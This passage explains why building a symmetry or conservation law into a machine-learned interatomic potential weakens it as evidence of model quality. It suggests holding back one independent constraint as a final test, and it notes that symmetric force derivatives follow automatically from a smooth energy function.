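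Optimising a model to pass a check can also make the check less useful as a sign of other qualities. A symmetry that a potential learns from data without special encouragement is some evidence that it has learned other regularities too, but a built-in symmetry is not. A potential that gives every arrangement of atoms zero energy is perfectly symmetric and conserves energy, but it is useless.

Developers could preserve some of this evidence by keeping one constraint out of training and design and using it only as a final test. The reserved constraint must not follow from the others. For example, if the forces come from a single smooth energy function, the matrix of their derivatives is automatically symmetric, so testing that symmetry would add no evidence.
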